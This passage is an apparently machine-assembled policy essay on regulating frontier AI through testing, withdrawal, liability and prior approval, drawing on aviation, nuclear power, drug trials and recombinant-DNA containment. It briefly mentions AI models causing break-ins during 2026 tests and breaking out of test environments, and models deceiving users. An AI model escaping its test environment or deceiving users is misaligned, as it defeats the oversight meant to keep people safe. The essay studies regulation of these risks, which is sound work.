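A test costs 0.3 and passes 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones. The product has an 81% chance of being good and passing, and a 2% chance of being bad and passing. If the firm releases it only after a pass, the expected value per year is (0.81 × 1) − (0.02 × 20) = 0.41. Withdrawing a bad product after the first year raises the expected value of each later year to 0.81 with the test and 0.9 without it.

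| Policy | First year | Next two years | Cost of test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and withdrawal | 0.41 | 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.3 | 1.73 |
| Test only | 0.41 | 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Withdrawal only | −1.1 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neither | −1.1 | 2 × −1.1 = −2.2 | 0 | −3.3 |

If the product goes on sale unless the test stops it, the test and withdrawal are substitutes. Withdrawal adds 4.0 without the test but only 0.8 with it, because the test stops most bad products before release. But if a regulator with neither tool can refuse the release, it gets 0 instead of −3.3. Withdrawal then adds 0.7 without the test and 0.8 with it, so the two are weak complements.

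The value for withdrawal alone is 0.7, even though the first year loses 1.1 on average, because the information gained in that year makes the next two worth more. Gans (2025) makes this argument for AI in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If harms come to light only through use, even a fairly pessimistic regulator may do best to allow wide use early, provided it can reverse the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption instead. In their model, society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting is more useful. Frontier models probably fall between these two cases, since a laboratory can measure hacking ability but cannot test everything that millions of users will try.

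### Three cut-offs for one belief

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies the same choice when evidence arrives gradually. In its model, a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses updates *q*, the probability that the product is good, as evidence comes in. Testing before release has a running cost. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different rate, but a bad product does harm while it remains on the market.

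The planner's best policy consists of three cut-offs:

- Before release, abandon the product if *q* falls to *s\**.
- Release it if *q* rises to *S\**, and keep testing in between.
- After release, withdraw it if *q* falls to *z\**.

The withdrawal cut-off *z\** lies between the other two. Suppose *s\** is 60%, *z\** is 80% and *S\** is 95% (invented figures). At 85%, the planner would not yet release a new product, because the burden of more testing is small compared with the possible harm. But it would keep a product on sale if it had already been released, because withdrawal is permanent in the model and later evidence may be favourable. At 70%, it would withdraw a product on sale but go on testing an unreleased one, because the unreleased product is not yet harming anyone.

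The worked example has similar cut-offs. Permanent release is worthwhile only if the chance of a good product is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the product can be withdrawn after a year, the cut-off falls to 20/23, or about 87%. Passing the test raises the chance from 90% to 98%, which is above both cut-offs, and failing lowers it to 53%, which is below both.

### Liability, withdrawal orders and prior approval

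A firm left to itself would ignore all three cut-offs. In the model, it earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one while the product is on sale, and other people bear the harm. It would therefore release the product at once, without testing, and never withdraw it. The firm also doesn't capture all the benefit of a good product, because some goes to people who don't pay for it.

Liability makes the firm pay for harm. If the firm captured all the benefits of a good product, full liability would lead it to choose what the planner would. When others share the benefits, full liability makes it too cautious. Suppose the firm in the worked example keeps a quarter of the benefit and loses the full 20 if the product is bad. Testing the product and releasing it if it passes would earn the firm (0.81 × 0.25 × 3) − (0.02 × 20) − 0.3 = −0.09, so it would drop a product worth 1.73 to society.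 If it stood to lose only 10, the same plan would earn it 0.11, and it would go ahead. Henry and colleagues find that the best level of liability is less than full. Even at that level, the firm gives up on testing too early and releases too early, because it pays the whole cost of gathering evidence but has less at stake than society does.

Liability also works badly when developers are too optimistic. Suppose a developer keeps all the benefit and would pay for all the harm, but puts the chance of a bad product at 1% instead of 10%. It values releasing without a test at (0.99 × 3) − (0.01 × 20) = 2.77 and testing first at 2.33, so it skips the test. At the 10% chance, society's expected benefit is then 0.7, compared with 1.73 if the developer had tested first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charging for harm fails this way whenever developers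 are more optimistic than everyone else. A tax adjusted for each developer's optimism would work in theory, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Under the policy they prefer, the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial with limited users, then uses the trial results to approve or withdraw the model. They cite Project Glasswing as an example of a developer restricting a model to learn about it.

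With withdrawal orders, the regulator decides when a product must be withdrawn and the firm decides everything else. The firm keeps its income from a bad product until the order arrives, so a release is worth more to it than under liability set to make it withdraw at the same belief. It therefore tests for longer before giving up and, when testing is cheap, releases sooner than under that liability. However, a firm that releases with stronger evidence starts further from the withdrawal cut-off and can expect longer on the market. If this effect dominates, the firm releases later than under liability.

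Henry and colleagues combine prior approval with withdrawal orders, so the regulator controls both release and withdrawal. The firm still decides how long to keep testing before it gives up. If it captures most of the benefit, it tests poor products for too long, hoping for a lucky run of results. Adding some liability corrects this, and the regulator can then use the planner's cut-offs. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm gives up too soon, and liability would make that worse. The best policy is then to drop liability and be lenient, approving and withdrawing at lower beliefs than *S\** and *z\**.

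Lenient approval of a dangerous product can still require far more evidence than strict approval of a fairly safe one, because all the planner's cut-offs rise as the possible harm grows. Leniency is meant to keep firms testing products they would otherwise abandon, though Henry and colleagues accept that subsidies for testing could do the same. Frontier models may well benefit many people who don't pay for them, but there is little sign of developers abandoning promising models because the rewards are too small. The case for leniency therefore looks weaker for frontier developers than for, say, vaccine makers.

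### When the first year does most of the harm

In the main model, a bad product does harm at a steady rate, so early withdrawal prevents most of it. But a frontier model that helped someone release a pathogen could do nearly all its harm before anyone thought of withdrawing it. The next table repeats the worked example, changing only the harm a bad product does in its first year. The harm in each later year is still 20 if the product stays on sale.

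| Policy | First-year harm of 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and withdrawal | 1.73 | 1.13 | 0.13 | −1.87 |
| Test only | 0.93 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −2.67 |
| Withdrawal only | 0.7 | −2.3 | −7.3 | −17.3 |
| Neither | −3.3 | −6.3 | −11.3 | −21.3 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the harm grows, not releasing the product moves from fourth place to first. At a harm of 50, withdrawal alone is worse than not releasing. At 200, even testing and withdrawal together are worse, because the first year is worth 0.81 − (0.02 × 200) = −3.19 and the next two years cannot make up for it. Being able to withdraw a tested product still adds 0.8 in every column, but this now matters much less than improving the test. If the test passed only 10% of bad products, testing with withdrawal would be worth 0.13 at a harm of 200, and release would barely be worthwhile.

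Henry and colleagues also consider harm that comes from a single accident. Everyone grows more confident in the product as long as nothing happens. The first accident proves that the product is bad and ends its sale, but only after the harm has occurred. Protection therefore depends on prior approval and liability.

Liability is weak against harms too large for a company to pay for. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a state bill that would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without the victim having to prove negligence or a defect. This would make cases easier to win but would not help if the developer were bankrupt. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the one at fault could not pay. Each would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, though a large enough disaster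 could bankrupt them all. Chen and Hua (*The Economic Journal*, 2026) find that a well-designed liability rule can deal with AI's ordinary risks, but that rules directly limiting extreme risks can work better for those risks.

The model also leaves out harm from testing itself, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Approval just before release comes too late to prevent such harm. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a scheme in which developers would need approval before developing a frontier model and again before deploying it.

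### When the firm controls the evidence

Henry and colleagues assume that test results are public, which they think is reasonable for medicines because drug companies must disclose their clinical trials. Suppose instead that the firm in the worked example can repeat a failed test and report only the pass. If the second result is independent of the first, 36% of bad products get through instead of 20%. A regulator that saw both the fail and the pass would put the chance of a good product at 84%, below the 87% needed, and refuse approval. When the firm can hide the failed test, the value of testing without withdrawal falls from 0.93 to 0.16, after paying for the extra tests. With withdrawal, it falls only from 1.73 to 1.60, so the power to withdraw matters more when the regulator cannot trust the evidence.

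*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains how a developer can also mislead with a single accurate result. A model may refuse every dangerous request in testing because it lacks the dangerous ability, or because the developer added safeguards that stop it from using that ability. In the second case, the model may be safe behind the developer's own filters but unsafe if its weights are published. A regulator that sees only the refusals cannot tell which case applies.

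Regulators may be too cautious when the evidence is doubtful. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) describes a regulator who expects critics to judge the decision later and so limits or delays approval, even when no new information is on the way.

The firm may also choose not to look for problems. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divert resources from building a product to investigate its harms, and a regulator who can investigate only after release. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that finds a harm is fined. If the regulator bans them, the firm could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but the efficient fine would take all the profit. Either way, fines and bans that work well after release give the firm no reason to investigate beforehand. One remedy in the model is to keep fines low enough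 for an honest firm to make money. A more direct remedy would be to require the tests by law, as prior approval does.

### When the product changes

In the model, a product is permanently good or bad, so evidence about it never goes out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists reasons this assumption fails for AI: the data a system receives can shift, people change how they use it, and new uses appear. Developers also replace the AI models behind their products. In the worked example, a product that has passed the test is worth about 0.49 a year. If the firm replaces it, possibly under the same name, with an untested version that again has a 10% chance of being bad, the expected value drops to −1.1.

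*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recommends testing an AI agent again whenever its autonomy, tools or surroundings change. This seems right for large changes, but a full test after every small update would not be worth the effort. Being able to change an AI system after release is also an advantage, which the economic models mostly leave out. Figueroa and colleagues, for example, mainly analyse products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos. An AI developer can often repair a filter and restore service within weeks, so withdrawal need not be permanent.

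### When withdrawal does not work

Withdrawal helps only if it is quick and complete. If people in the worked example needed two years to recognise a bad product, withdrawal without a test would be worth −1.3 instead of 0.7. The value of combining a test with withdrawal would fall less, from 1.73 to 1.33. The results are the same if people recognise the product after a year but withdrawal succeeds only half the time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, there is less reason to learn through wide use and more reason to be cautious, though a small initial release can still be worthwhile.

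Even a model on the developer's own servers can be expensive to withdraw if hospitals and banks have built their systems around it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) finds that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it is expected to do harm on balance and undoing it would cost more than a certain threshold. In the worked example without a test, that threshold is 7, because a 10% chance of withdrawal makes the expected cost 0.7, which equals the policy's entire expected value. With the test, the chance of withdrawal is 2%, so the same withdrawal cost reduces the expected value by only 0.14.

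Firms can deliberately make an approval harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook made itself harder to break up by integrating its systems with WhatsApp's after the acquisition. An AI developer could similarly encourage customers to depend on a model before anyone has finished assessing it. A regulator could approve a model only on the condition that withdrawing it remains practical, for instance by requiring the developer to keep running an older model that customers could switch back to.

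## Aviation and nuclear power: inspection and learning from accidents

Airlines and nuclear power stations both rely on testing before use and on learning from operation afterwards, and both have decades of results to judge by. Aviation has learned mostly from accidents and near misses. Nuclear power can tolerate far fewer accidents, so it depends more on inspectors who look for problems at plants that seem to be running well.

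### From a new design to a changed rule

An American airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it carries passengers, as Elias explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). A type certificate confirms that the design met the safety rules in analysis, inspections and tests. A production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. If a design has a feature the rules do not cover, such as a new kind of automated control, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

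The FAA keeps collecting evidence after an aircraft enters service. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects, and FAA staff search the reports for patterns. If they find a dangerous fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace the part. The FAA can also change the rules for later designs.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It was part of the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still is, until it became independent in 1975 after a scandal over the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The pilots landed safely and the Board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, and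 all 346 people on board died.

The separation matters because an investigator often has to ask whether the regulator approved a bad design or ignored a warning. FAA staff may help with an investigation, but the Board excludes them when it determines the probable cause. The Board cannot order anyone to act on its findings. McCray and colleagues cite a count of well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, of which the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80%. This is a good record for an advisory body, although minor recommendations count as much as ones that would have prevented a crash.

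A collision near Washington in January 2025 shows what can happen when the FAA does not act. An army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, killing 67 people. The NTSB later counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within a nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other. *ANS to HR 7613* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2026), the text of a bill, summarises the NTSB's findings that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed the data it held, and had not acted on earlier recommendations.

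Near misses like these are useful only if somebody records them, and the pilot or mechanic who made the mistake may be the only witness. People who expect to lose their job for reporting a mistake will keep quiet. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* therefore bars the FAA from releasing reports submitted through its voluntary safety programmes unless it first removes identifying details. Another scheme, which NASA has run since 1976, protects pilots from a fine or suspension for most unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. It does not cover crimes or accidents. These protections keep some information from the public, but people would never have reported much of it without them.

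### How much of the improvement came from institutions

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a drop in risk by a factor of about 39. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

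Nobody has convincingly divided this improvement between technology and institutions, and there may be no sensible way to do it. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some airlines had already begun to fit a device that warned pilots when they were too close to the ground, and after the crash the FAA required it on all large airliners. Suppose the device prevents 80% of such crashes and half the fleet would have carried it without the rule (invented figures). The device would then prevent 40% of these crashes without the rule and 80% with it. The additional 40% can't be credited to the rule alone, because the rule would prevent no crashes without the device.

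Comparing countries gives a rough idea of what institutions contribute to aviation safety. Airlines around the world buy similar aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the death risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times that in the safest group. Training, maintenance and supervision probably explain much of the gap, but older aircraft and poorly equipped airports explain some of it, so better regulators cannot account for the whole difference.

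### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. For more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the product well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and review new or critical ones itself.

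*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they made the aircraft less stable. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

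Boeing's people knew about several of the dangers:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed.
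- In 2015 another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The captain of that earlier flight recorded the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew had no record of what had worked.

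Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond. By December its own analysis suggested that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

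### What the inquiries concluded and what the law changed

The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. The House committee's staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had captured the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate, and considered even extensive delegation safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA's Boeing office had too few specialists, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

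The second view fits the wider record better, since the same system had approved many aircraft with excellent safety records. But the extent of delegation is hard to separate from the FAA's ignorance, because an agency that delegates most of the work gets less practice at it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Better compliance alone would therefore not have prevented the crashes.

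A law enacted on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual unless it found a reason to limit the delegation. Congress repealed that requirement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. It must also assign its own advisers to them and audit each company's unit at least every seven years. Elias notes that the 2020 Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on these employees, and neither the company nor the FAA may forbid them to talk to FAA staff.

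The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to activate only once per event. Other fixes have taken longer. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against its delegated staff. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still open, including one to update the rules for new technology on existing models.

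The most useful detail for frontier AI is that Boeing's own experts spotted the danger, but their knowledge did not reach anyone at the FAA who could act on it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure". An outside assessor of AI therefore needs a way to hear from a developer's staff without managers blocking it. American law now protects such conversations between the FAA and the Boeing employees who act for it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, by contrast, involves OpenAI when an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo.

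The redesign of MCAS suggests a second precaution. Boeing made the system more powerful after the FAA had learned about a fairly mild version. An AI assessor who agrees to let the developer assess a minor component should get to reconsider when the developer changes it. Otherwise the developer decides both how important a change is and whether anyone else will check it.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

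The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They have an office on site and immediate access to the plant, and employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits how long inspectors stay at one site, normally to seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

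An inspector who lives near a plant and visits it every day can still miss an important fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. They had enough access to find it, but they also needed to know that rust and acid deposits in that place were a serious warning.

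### INPO, an inspectorate that the industry runs

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the utilities that owned America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They reasoned that another accident at any plant could force them all to close.

INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. They watch people at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as self-regulation through peer review, in which members gave INPO "ample authority" to press them for changes.

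Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit problems, and an engineer from a similar plant can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they would be far more reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies, reported that INPO's ratings affect what plants pay for insurance. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), a single mutual insurer, NEIL, provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. A badly rated plant therefore can't easily avoid higher premiums by switching insurers.

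Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, rather than to federal authority. The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania casts doubt on this. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

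### How much INPO improved performance

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year. Both trends are encouraging, because a plant that breaks down often is probably not well run. But neither measures the chance of a severe accident. Davis-Besse, for example, produced plenty of electricity while its reactor lid corroded.

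INPO also cannot take credit for all the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms after the accident. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and grouping them under fewer owners raised their output by about 10%. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

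Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, objects that INPO is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, which do not want new competitors. An industry body for AI could have the same fault if the largest developers wrote standards that only they could afford to meet. However, Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that in July INPO admitted TerraPower, a newcomer with a different kind of reactor. INPO took more than four decades to admit its first advanced reactor company, though partly because few had existed.

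### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering standards | Detailed, with target failure rates | Detailed, with targets for core damage | Few, with no agreed failure rates |
| Small failures to learn from | Many, reported to shared databases | Fewer, shared through INPO | Very many, mostly in companies' own records |
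| Time between major versions | Years | Decades | Months |
| Worst plausible first accident | Hundreds of deaths | Evacuation of a region and lasting contamination | Unknown, possibly much larger |

An FAA-style certificate is hard to copy for frontier AI because the field lacks engineering standards. Aircraft designers must show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this because they have measured how often most parts fail. Nobody can yet calculate how often a model will deceive its user. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also warned that rules become less complete as systems grow more complex, so even an aircraft that complies with them may be unsafe.

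INPO's method depends less on settled science because its teams examine how people run a plant as well as the condition of the equipment. A similar team at an AI developer could check whether test machines were really offline, who read the logs, and what happened the last time someone raised a concern. These checks would have been useful before the break-ins of 2026.

AI developers have plenty of small failures to study, but they lack a shared place to report them and an independent body to look for patterns across companies. Small failures are most useful for predicting large ones when both have the same cause. The cargo door that came off a DC-10 over Ontario in 1972 was a nearly perfect warning of the DC-10 crash near Paris in 1974. A model that breaks out of a test environment may be a useful warning of worse behaviour by later models, but a model's everyday mistakes are weak evidence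 of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

The speed of change is a more serious difficulty. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and a type certificate normally lasts indefinitely. Anthropic released two successors to Claude Mythos Preview within six months. A visit every two years would miss several generations of models, and a year-long investigation like the NTSB's into the Washington collision might explain a fault in a model that nobody still used. However, findings about a company's habits would stay useful for longer, and a developer can repair a model on its own servers much faster than Boeing could repair the MAX, which was grounded for 20 months.

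The possible size of a first accident limits what AI developers can borrow from aviation. Airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes that killed thousands of people over several decades, and the industry could survive each one and improve. That method is unacceptable if the first accident could kill millions. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment building kept almost all the radioactive material inside. The nuclear industry learned from a severe accident without suffering its full consequences because engineers had planned for such a failure as well as trying to prevent it.

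Developers have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's containment building once a model's weights are public or a user has copied dangerous instructions. An AI accident investigator would therefore need to start with events that hurt nobody, as the NTSB can with near misses. It would also need a legal right of access to records, a right that METR lacks.

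## Medicines, genetic engineering and self-driving cars: release in stages

Another way to keep a first accident small is to limit how many people a new product can reach until there is evidence about its risks. Drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen people before they test it on thousands. In the 1970s, biologists did their riskiest genetic experiments in sealed laboratories and relaxed the rules as they learned more. In California, a company must test its self-driving cars with a person at the wheel before it can run them without a driver. In each field, somebody has to decide when the next stage can begin, usually based on evidence that the company or the researcher holds.

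### How a medicine reaches patients

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. A separate ethics board must also approve the plan. Trials usually go through three phases.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | What the company needs to show before going on |
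|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people can tolerate |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that the drug works, and no unacceptable side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | That the drug works and its benefits outweigh its harms |

The company decides whether to continue after each of the first two phases, although the FDA can halt a trial at any time. After phase 3, the FDA decides whether the company can sell the drug, and it requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. By the agency's rough figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through phase 3. About 6% pass all three, though companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons. Henry and colleagues cite an average of twelve years for the process, counting from the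 first laboratory tests.

Starting with a small group limits harm only if there is time to notice bad effects before more people are exposed. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart, without waiting to see how the first one reacted. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The dose was one five-hundredth of what had seemed safe in monkeys. European regulators now advise companies to leave a gap between dosing the first few people.

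### Monitoring after approval

Even a drug trial with 3,000 people can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, just as a small sandbox test can miss a rare problem. McCray and colleagues add that people in trials tend to be healthier and more alike than the patients who later take the drug.

For many years the FDA relied mainly on doctors to report problems with drugs after approval. To file a report, a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, question the decision to prescribe it and find the time. The reports also could not show how well a drug worked in ordinary use, or whether it was safe for conditions the FDA had not approved it to treat.

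The painkiller Vioxx exposed these weaknesses. It went on sale in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking another painkiller, but the manufacturer, Merck, argued that the other drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

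In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, proposed a full review of every new drug after five years on the market. Under the plan, the FDA office that approves drugs would have shared the decision with a stronger safety office, for much the same reason that accident investigators are separate from the aviation regulator. Congress did not adopt the whole plan, but in 2007 it let the FDA order new studies and label changes after approval. Congress also told the agency to build a system for searching medical records, where patterns can show up that no single doctor has noticed.

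### Selling a drug while the trials continue

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA began to grant "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases. A company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be shown to shrink tumours before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Patients who cannot wait get the drug years earlier, but some take a drug that does not work.

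The confirming trials are often late. The health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from finishing a trial that might go badly, and patients have less reason to join one in which they might get a placebo.

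Confirmatory trials also don't always show that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had shown this benefit for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, some based on another surrogate. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still undecided.

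Withdrawing a drug could take years even after a clear failure. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the trial to confirm its benefit found none, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and a company that does not pursue the trial diligently breaks the law. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure that still gives the company an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal. Starting the trial early may help most, because patients are easier to recruit before every doctor can prescribe the drug.

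### From the Asilomar meeting to the laboratory guidelines

The FDA had long experience of medicines when it built this system, but biologists had almost no experience to draw on when they learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so Berg postponed the experiment.

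In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. No law enforced this pause, but researchers appear to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end it. They agreed that most experiments could resume with containment that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous should wait.

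The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and showers. They also set three levels of biological containment, which used bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest, EK1, was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA in natural conditions. EK3 required further tests to confirm this, including tests in animals. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed an EK2 strain that needed a chemical not found in the human gut to grow.

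Researchers could partly make up for a less secure laboratory by using weaker bacteria, and vice versa. For experiments on random pieces of human or monkey DNA, the guidelines accepted either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. But a weakened strain was not enough by itself, because ten litres of culture can hold about 10 trillion bacteria. If one in 100 million survived a spill, 100,000 would still be alive. The guidelines ruled out cultures of more than ten litres for DNA known to make harmful products.

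Committees checked that researchers used the right containment level. The researcher first estimated an experiment's risk. A committee at the university inspected the laboratory, and NIH's reviewers checked the proposed containment before the agency paid for the work. A national committee advised on new strains and on changes to the levels. From 1978, at least a fifth of each local committee's members had to come from outside the institution.

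This is the clearest case of technical containment and institutional review being designed together. Reviewers had defined containment levels to check, so they did not have to argue about safety from scratch each time. The guidelines also gave Curtiss a reason to develop a safer strain, because researchers who used it could do experiments that were otherwise prohibited.

The system still depended on people following it. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material, but the public heard about it only months later, from a journalist.

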